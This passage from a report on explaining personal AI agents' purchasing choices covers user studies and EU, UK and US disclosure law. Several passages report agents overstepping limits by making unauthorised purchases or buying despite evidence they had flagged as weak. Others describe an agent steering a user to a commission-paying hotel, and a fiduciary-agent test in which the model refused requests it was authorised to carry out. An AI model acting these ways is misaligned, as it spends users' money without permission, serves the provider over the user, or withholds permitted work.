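Even an accurate comparison may contain too much to take in. Comparing three hotels on six attributes produces 18 facts, before the person considers how much each attribute matters. Spatharioti and colleagues examined search engine records and found that people often look up one car and one feature at a time. A contrastive explanation gives the person less to take in, but it can leave out too much, such as the near tie between laptops A and B or a rejected option like laptop C. The person can't discover these omissions by reading the explanation carefully.

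A person may also form preferences while reading the agent's reasons. Someone who has never cared where her hotel room is may start to care when the agent praises a hotel for its rooms at the back. Her approval is then weak evidence that the agent understood what she originally wanted, because the explanation helped create the preference that the hotel satisfies.

The closest evidence concerns opinions of products. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people considered buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and rubbish bags for a friend. They read the seller's description of each product, then half read an AI summary of its reviews followed by four customer reviews, and half read the reviews first. The researchers reversed judgements in Amazon's own summaries to make some positive and others negative.

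The summary moved people's attitudes towards its verdict by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had a similar influence in either position. Negative summaries moved attitudes much more than positive ones did, by about 1.5 points compared with 0.3 when the summary came first. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. They probably didn't realise how much the summaries had affected them, just as people overlook other influences on their choices.

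The experiment measured how people felt about a product, not how much weight they gave each attribute, so it supports the worry about preferences only indirectly. As a precaution, the agent could ask the person what matters to her before showing a recommendation, but its questions could steer her choice too, as one-sided questions did in Li's experiment.

### Before approval, afterwards or on request

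An explanation can help a traveller stop a bad purchase only if it arrives before they approve it. A later explanation can still help them cancel the purchase or correct the agent for next time. Giving reasons only on request spares people who don't want them, but helps only those who know to ask.

People may make better decisions when explanations are timed in a way they dislike. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that made people think before relying on an AI, for instance by making them wait for its explanation. This reduced over-reliance, though people also rejected more of the AI's correct answers. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A provider that chooses a design by user ratings could therefore choose one that leads to worse decisions.

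The same conflict affects how long an explanation should be. Wardatzky's participants preferred longer and denser explanations, but people in the maze experiments needed explanations they could check at a glance. One line is probably enough for a purchase that is cheap and easy to return. A traveller has more reason to read before making a non-refundable booking, and the agent could show her any assumption it made, any requirement it couldn't confirm and the best option it rejected. This advice is an inference from the maze and quiz experiments, which didn't compare giving the same reasons before a purchase with giving them afterwards.

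### Approval without protection

Asking for approval more often doesn't guarantee careful decisions. The usual worry is approval fatigue, where people who get many requests start approving them without reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that a provider could check whether people spend less time on each review but keep approving at the same rate, or take no longer over complicated actions than over simple ones. A provider could also plant known errors and count how many of them people catch.

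People can also approve too much when they get few requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. In another, an AI reviewer let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

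| | Approve every action | AI reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Lounge pass approved when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

The group with the most requests blocked the most unrequested actions, so fatigue doesn't explain the result. The gap between the AI reviewer and people's own rules could be due to chance. The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually said yes. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, although their protection differed.

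Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might want a lounge pass. The money was also imaginary. The requests described each action neutrally, so an agent that adds persuasive reasons might get even more approvals.

### Learning when to ask

An agent could instead learn which purchases a particular person wants to approve. *Preference Is Not Permission* calls this boundary the auto-purchase line. Fifteen people played the part of a shopper with a given history and judged up to 270 possible purchases of clothes and hotel stays. For each purchase, they chose the most the agent was allowed to do: not buy, ask first or buy automatically.

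The researchers started with an ideal case in which the product suited the shopper, the evidence settled her main concern, the price was normal and she could return it. They then changed one condition at a time, for example by making the sale final. Even in the ideal case, people did not let the agent buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgements, and in 33 of those they wanted it to ask first. People agreed with one another only slightly. They allowed automatic purchase in 50% of judgements about hotels and 25% of those about clothes.

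A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's own judgements predicted whether they would allow an automatic purchase in other cases with a median accuracy of 79%. That is only slightly better than never buying clothes automatically, which would be right about 75% of the time. Of the purchases the model would have made automatically, the person had allowed only about 64%, compared with roughly 50% for the best choice of AI model and instructions. What the statistical model learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels, at least for the one person who judged every case.

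An agent also needs to act on the doubts it reports. In 60% of the cases where the study's 16 language models bought a product despite weak evidence about the shopper's main concern, they had marked that evidence as missing or conflicting. A principal who read that warning after payment would learn that the agent had recorded a good reason to stop and bought anyway. When a separate, cheaper model checked the evidence, it stopped all of these purchases. With the most permissive instructions, this check led to 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agents had always asked. The test supplied the evidence on tidy cards, so the check may work less well on real shop pages.

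### Letting the person edit the preferences

If the agent keeps a readable list of what it believes she wants, she can correct its beliefs before they affect another choice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, propose such a list under the name "user-controlled intent layer". Shops and streaming services already keep profiles of their users, but they store them in forms that only machines can read. Liu and colleagues want people to be able to see which preferences they stated and which the system inferred, how long each applies, and what the agent may do without asking. For the woman travelling to Edinburgh, part of the list might read:

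| Preference | Source | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| At most £150 a night | She said so | This trip |
| Quiet matters a lot | Inferred from an old email about a noisy room | All hotels |
| Ask before any non-refundable booking | She said so | All trips |

She can see at once that the agent has given too much weight to one bad night, and she can limit the second entry to work trips. Given what Gema and colleagues found, an explanation of a single booking might never mention the email. The column for where a preference applies matters because people want different things at different times. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who values efficiency on business trips and beauty on holiday.

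A readable profile has drawbacks. It gathers information from a user's inbox, purchases and travel in one place, and may include things she never told anyone. Her instructions may also conflict with her behaviour, as when she asks for cheap hotels but keeps booking expensive ones, and somebody has to decide which the agent should follow. Liu and colleagues describe these problems in a position paper but don't test a system. If people fill in such a profile the way Yan's participants wrote their rules, many entries will just be "ask".

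Editing the profile helps only if the agent follows it. *Preference Is Not Permission* tested this by turning each person's judgements into a short list of rules and adding it to the models' instructions. All 16 models then made fewer unauthorised purchases. In cases where the model should have held back, GPT-5-mini's rate of buying anyway fell from 74% to 20%, but Qwen3-Next-80B's fell only from 87% to 48%. The models also became too cautious, missing 36% of the purchases people would have allowed, up from 15%. A provider could check whether an edit works by rerunning some of her saved requests with the old entry and the new one, then show her where the agent would have chosen a different hotel.

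## What does the law require the person to be told?

No general law in the EU, the UK or the US clearly gives a person the right to learn why their agent chose one option over another. Data protection law entitles people to explanations of some automated decisions about them, and consumer law can require a business to reveal that a seller paid to be favored. Neither was written for cases where a company's software compares options on someone's behalf.

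To test each rule, suppose that the £138 hotel in Edinburgh pays the agent's provider extra commission to be favoured. The agent books it without mentioning the £121 guesthouse, and the woman asks why. She would want to know about the commission, the guesthouse and the old email that made the agent look for quiet rooms, and which of them decided the choice. How much of this she can insist on being told depends on whether a rule is binding law, a regulator's guidance on how it reads that law, or a proposal that is not yet enforceable.

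### The right to an explanation in the GDPR

The best-known legal right to an explanation is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a company makes such a decision, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

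The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a ruling of February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If the company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it has to show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much she may see.

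This standard is demanding because the words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. A plausible story written after the refusal would fail if the score was produced another way. The Court also endorsed a form of counterfactual explanation.

Whether Article 22 covers the hotel booking is much less certain. The argument that it does is that the agent committed the woman to paying £276 for two nights, and a contract is a legal effect. The Austrian case also suggests that the sum need not be large. But the GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement, where an organisation judges the person for its own purposes. Here, the woman set the task herself and nobody judged her. If she also approved the booking, the provider can argue that the decision was hers and therefore not solely automated.

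The Court's 2023 ruling in *SCHUFA* partly answers that last argument. The Court treated a credit score as a decision in its own right when a lender "draws strongly" on it. A principal who approves nearly everything her agent recommends also draws strongly on its recommendations. But the comparison is imperfect, because the lender used the score to decide about someone else, while the principal uses the recommendations to decide for herself.

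Even if Article 22 applied, she might get only part of the answer. The right concerns how the company used her personal data, and the Court's "what if" is about how changing that data would have changed the result. The provider could tell her that without the old email, the agent would have booked the guesthouse, but it might not have to mention the hotel's commission, because that isn't data about her. A lawyer could argue that favouring partners was part of the procedure "actually applied", but the ruling doesn't settle the point.

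Whether or not Article 22 applies, anyone can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them and, if they didn't supply it, ask where it came from. If the provider has stored "wants quiet rooms" in her profile, she can ask to see that entry. The provider normally has a month to reply, so this right can help her correct the profile before her next trip but won't help her decide whether to approve a booking.

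### The AI Act's narrower right

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only when the decision relies on a high-risk system from a list that includes recruitment, education, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not hotel booking. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

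The right is also awkward to apply to personal agents because it is a right against the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for private purposes. A company that uses AI to reject a job applicant is clearly a deployer, but a woman who uses an agent to book her own holiday is not, and the company that runs the agent might argue that it only supplies the system.

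If the agent applied for a loan on her behalf and the lender refused, Article 86 could give her a right to an explanation of the refusal. It probably would not give her a right to know why the agent chose that lender over a cheaper one.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is unlikely to help many people before then.

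### Ranking criteria and paid placement

EU consumer law is more relevant to the partner hotel case. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which member states must write into national law, a business that lets consumers search the products of different sellers must describe the main factors behind its ranking and their relative importance. The directive also bans search results that don't clearly disclose adverts or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. According to its 2019 amendment, a higher commission can count as such a payment, but an ordinary listing fee doesn't.

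If the hotel pays extra to be favoured, the provider would probably have to disclose the payment. If every hotel pays the same commission rate, the ban probably doesn't apply, although the provider would still earn more from a more expensive one.

The amendment requires only a general description of the ranking, which a business need not tailor to each search. The woman might read that the agent considers price, location and partner status without learning that partner status put this hotel ahead. It is also unclear how rules about search results apply to an agent that books one hotel and shows no results. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence a business gives to products, whatever technology it uses. Presenting a single hotel arguably gives it all the prominence, but a provider could reply that it offered no ranking.

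A broader rule in the same directive may matter more. Businesses must not mislead consumers by what they state or leave out, if this is likely to change a consumer's decision. These decisions include whether to keep a product or exercise a contractual right, so the rule still applies after payment. The provider may have no duty to give reasons, but any reasons it gives must not mislead. For example, the agent might say it chose the hotel for its quiet rooms, when it would have chosen another without the commission. If the consumer then lets the free cancellation period pass, the provider may have broken the law even if the rooms are quiet.

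She would struggle to prove it, because the same answer could be honest. The directive lets courts and authorities require a business to back up its factual claims. The provider could do this by rerunning the saved request without the instruction to favour partners, a test that no private customer can run on a provider's system.

### How UK regulators read existing law

The CMA relies on similar rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which is binding. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, it concludes that an agent which steers, pressures or misleads people in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to be breaking the law. It cites its existing cases against websites that made false claims of urgency. Those cases depended on the effect on people's decisions, and the CMA expects to treat agents the same way.

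The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published alongside that report, gives an example very similar to the Edinburgh booking. A business offers an AI agent that asks customers for their preferences, then finds and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects the business to disclose prominently "how much of the market has been looked at", what data the agent searched and any limitations of the results. The results should match the customer's criteria. The business should also be open about how it ranks the results, and "any links with suppliers should be transparently disclosed".

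The business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. Breaches of consumer law can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and orders to compensate customers. The Act behind the guidance is legally binding, but the guidance itself is not, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026).

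By this standard, the provider should tell the woman about the partnership. It should also tell her that the agent read only 30 of the 300 listings, which the EU's rules on ranking don't clearly require. But the example doesn't call for an explanation of each choice. A provider could plausibly comply with one standing notice: "We search one booking site, read the first 30 results, rank them by fit and earn more from partner hotels." The notice would be accurate and useful, but it wouldn't include the guesthouse, and she couldn't tell from it whether the commission decided her booking.

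A case study in *Agentic AI and consumers* goes a little further. It describes an agent that manages someone's shopping and finances, and lists "hidden incentives or biased recommendations" among the risks. Its suggested safeguards include training the agent to disclose its limitations, incentives and affiliations, keeping strong audit logs, and settling who is liable if the agent exceeds its instructions. The CMA offers the case study as an illustration, so it has less force than the guidance.

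The CMA (2026) has since applied its approach to a real product, Meta's Muse, in a statement issued on 24 November 2026, the day Muse launched in the UK. A provider has to present its agent in a way that matches how it works, explain the implications of giving it more access or autonomy, and make it easy to control. Its terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta made its terms fairer after several weeks of talks with the CMA, which is still reviewing how Muse works in practice. These requirements mostly concern the agent as a product, so they would help the woman decide whether to let an agent book hotels, but not whether this hotel was a good choice.

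The CMA coordinates this work with the financial, data protection and communications regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's foresight paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, surveys the opportunities and risks. The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to personal agents. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what the regulators expect of firms that launch these agents. These documents help providers predict enforcement, but they cannot give the woman a right that legislation doesn't contain.

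Data protection law could yet require the person to be told more. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of Article 22, and the Information Commissioner's Office has consulted on accompanying guidance. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* describes the draft guidance as relevant to many systems that recommend or rank, as well as those that approve or refuse. But the rewritten rules still focus on decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, so it remains doubtful whether they cover the hotel choice.

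### Endorsements, listed decisions and a draft bill in the US

In the US, the main binding rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) interprets this in its Endorsement Guides to mean that people who endorse a product must disclose any connection with the seller that could affect how much weight the audience gives the endorsement, unless the audience would expect it.

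*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that the guides should in theory cover agents, but questions whether regulators will enforce them, especially where an agent acts without involving the person. The guides also fit some agents better than others. If the agent recommends the hotel to the woman, or praises it when she asks why, it has given something like an endorsement. If it books the hotel silently, there may be no message to attach a disclosure to.

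The FTC has brought cases about AI, but none has settled this question yet. For example, it acted against DoNotPay for exaggerating what its "AI lawyer" could do. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that these cases concerned deceptive marketing, while the problem with an agent choosing a partner hotel is that the company's interests differ from its user's. They see more promise in the FTC's power over unfair practices, which it has used against manipulative website design.

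State laws on automated decisions have the same limits as the AI Act. Colorado passed the first comprehensive one in 2024, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement is narrower and centres on transparency and limited consumer rights. These laws apply when a system makes or substantially contributes to decisions in listed areas such as employment, housing and insurance, so they are unlikely to cover an agent's choice of hotel for a weekend.

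In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would apply directly to personal agents but is not yet law. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026), Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and wants agents to act like fiduciaries, who must by law put someone else's interests first. The draft would forbid agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment. This could make the more expensive booking illegal, even if the agent explained it well.

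### Does agency law apply to a software agent?

If the woman had hired a human agent, she would have a much stronger claim to an answer. Under US common law, agents must make reasonable efforts to tell the person they represent any facts that matter to the task or that the person would want to know. They also may not take secret commissions. A human agent who booked the partner hotel on those terms would have to disclose the payment and very probably the guesthouse, which met her requirements for £17 a night less.

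It is hard to identify who owes the person a duty to inform them. Software can't owe this duty because it has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that most law on delegation assumes an agent the law recognises.

The company that runs the AI agent could owe the duty, but Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose it. Under agency law, the principal must control the agent, and they think a user has too little direct control over what the company does. They therefore treat agency law as a template for new legislation.

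The argument about control is open to question, because clients rarely supervise their lawyers or brokers step by step, and a user who sets a price limit and can cancel the task has some control too. Consent may be a bigger obstacle, because an agency relationship also requires the agent to agree to act for the principal. A company can't escape the relationship just by denying it in its terms, but a court would take the terms into account.

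Those terms give users little to rely on. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April and found that no provider accepted duties of loyalty or agency, though none expressly denied an agency relationship. The terms left the risk with the user through accuracy warnings, disclaimers and caps on liability, and paying for a better plan generally didn't change this. OpenAI's agreement for business customers did state that the parties are independent contractors and not agents. The survey predates ChatGPT Wallet and doesn't cover Muse, so the terms that govern purchases may now differ.

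Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* is more hopeful, arguing that existing law has begun to anticipate agents that put the user first. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every US state has adopted, does recognise that software can conclude a contract for someone. That lets the hotel hold the woman to her booking, but it doesn't by itself require the provider to be loyal to her.

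### Writing the duties into a contract

Greenwood proposes that providers accept specific duties by contract instead of waiting for the courts. Companies that sell software to law firms already often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because the firm's communications with clients could otherwise lose their legal protection. Greenwood thinks providers could sell the same commitments to consumers, perhaps as a premium service.

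The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative's *Agent Fiduciary Contract v0.2* shows what such terms could look like. The provider promises to put the user's interests before its own, disclose conflicts of interest before the agent proceeds, give the user enough information to make an informed decision, and keep a clear record of every action. Under this contract, the woman would learn about the commission before the agent booked. The contract doesn't expressly require the agent to name the best option it rejected, but she could argue that she needed to know it to make an informed decision.

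The contract also treats UETA as requiring that the user be able to review and correct a transaction before it becomes final, and as letting her undo it if she had no such chance. This goes further than the statute's wording, which protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as a shopper who orders 11 items instead of one from a shop's automated checkout. The partner hotel was the agent's choice, not the user's error, so the contract may promise her more here than the statute would give her.

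Greenwood tested whether a model would follow duties of this kind by having GPT-4o mini act as a fiduciary agent in 47 scenarios. An AI judge approved its behaviour in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. When it failed, it tended to refuse requests it had the authority to carry out. It also passed every check for being swayed by a seller's payment, but only three scenarios included such a check. That is far too few to show that a contract would stop the behaviour in the sponsored-flight experiments, where telling models to consider only the customer's interests made some of them worse.

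### The written reasons that advisers owe their clients

Financial regulation can require an adviser to give a client individual reasons for a recommendation. In the EU, a firm that advises an ordinary client on investments normally has to give the client a written statement before the transaction, setting out the advice and how it meets the client's preferences and objectives. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's rules for products such as personal pensions also require the adviser to explain possible disadvantages.

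The EU's insurance rules come even closer to requiring an answer to "why this one?". Someone who advises a customer on a policy has to explain why that product would best meet the customer's demands and needs. An adviser who claims to have made a fair and personal analysis must base it on a sufficiently large number of the contracts on the market. Applied to hotels, these rules would require the agent to state what the woman asked for, explain how the hotel meets those wishes and search widely enough to justify calling it the best.

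But an investment adviser can truthfully state that a fund is suitable without revealing that they chose it for its commission. A separate EU rule bars advisers who claim to be independent from keeping commissions from the companies whose products they recommend, rather than relying on clients to detect the conflict of interest from the adviser's stated reasons.

The line between regulated advice and ordinary shopping could produce odd results for agents. If the Edinburgh agent also advised on a £15 travel insurance policy in the EU, the insurance rules might entitle the woman to a personal explanation of the policy, though some cheap add-on cover is exempt. She would have no equivalent right for the £276 hotel. Extending the full regime to shopping would be excessive, however, because people don't need a suitability report for everyday purchases such as printer ink.

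This is how the main rules and proposals would apply to the partner hotel:

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Must she hear about the commission? | Must she hear why the guesthouse lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Binding | Unclear | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Binding law, but duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 | No | No |
| EU rules on ranking and paid placement | Binding through national law | Probably, if the hotel paid for preference | No, only how ranking works in general |
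| UK consumer law, as the CMA reads it | Act binding, guidance not | Yes | No, but any reason given must not mislead |
| FTC Act and Endorsement Guides | Act binding, guides interpret it | Probably, if the agent recommends the hotel | No |
| Colorado's replacement law | Enacted state law | Probably not | Probably not |
| US agency law | Binding where an agency relationship exists | Yes | Very probably |
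| Agent Fiduciary Contract | Model terms that a provider may adopt | Yes, before booking | Arguably |
| AI AGENT Act | Discussion draft | Unclear; it would forbid harmful self-dealing | Unclear |

### A duty of loyalty or the law as it stands

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure can't solve the problem, even if regulators enforce it. A notice protects people only if they have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, as well as a reasonable alternative. People who review an agent's choices often lack that time, attention and skill. They may also never see the options the agent rejected, and an agent with enough authority may act without showing them anything first.

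The brief therefore proposes a legal duty of loyalty for companies that develop and deploy agents. They would have to disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent. They could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They could use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. The agent would need the user's express approval for certain high-stakes actions. The brief compares the ban on steering to the EU's Digital Markets Act, but that Act stops the largest platforms from favouring their own products, so it wouldn't cover a partner's hotel.

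The CMA, by contrast, maintains that existing consumer law already applies to agents, and warns in *Agentic AI and consumers* that "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" could stifle innovation and growth. The two sides disagree partly because they are writing under different legal systems. The CMA can enforce a recent Act with large fines, while Genasci Smith and colleagues face a patchwork of state laws and a federal regulator that has not yet applied its powers to steering by agents.

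They also differ on what should happen when a provider discloses its interest and the agent still picks the worse option. Suppose the woman reads, before approving, that the agent favours partner hotels. Under a disclosure regime, the provider has a good defence because she knew and could have refused, but a duty of loyalty would still make it liable if the hotel served her materially worse than the guesthouse. The CMA regards harmful steering as probably unlawful in itself. But its detailed guidance on recommendations consists largely of things to disclose, and a provider that followed it would be hard to prosecute over a single poor hotel choice.

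A duty of loyalty is also difficult to apply, because someone has to decide whether the hotel was materially worse, and the provider can reply that it is six minutes from the station while the guesthouse is twelve. A court would learn more from rerunning the agent without the instruction to favour partners, to see whether it still chose the hotel. The same evidence would also show whether the agent's stated reason was misleading under consumer law, so both approaches depend on providers keeping the records needed to rerun the choice.

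The brief's scope is also narrower than its examples suggest. It recommends starting with sectors that are already regulated, such as healthcare and finance, which would at first leave out its own example of a travel agent that books a more expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones.

Genasci Smith and colleagues also don't expect individual users to enforce the duty. The person harmed can't see the breach, and £34 over two nights is not worth a lawsuit. They want companies to report to the FTC any serious departures from users' instructions, and they give booking a costly partner hotel as an example of the harm. The CMA has opened an online form where people can describe their experience of Muse and other agents. The woman could use it to complain about a noisy room, but she couldn't report the commission unless she found out about it.
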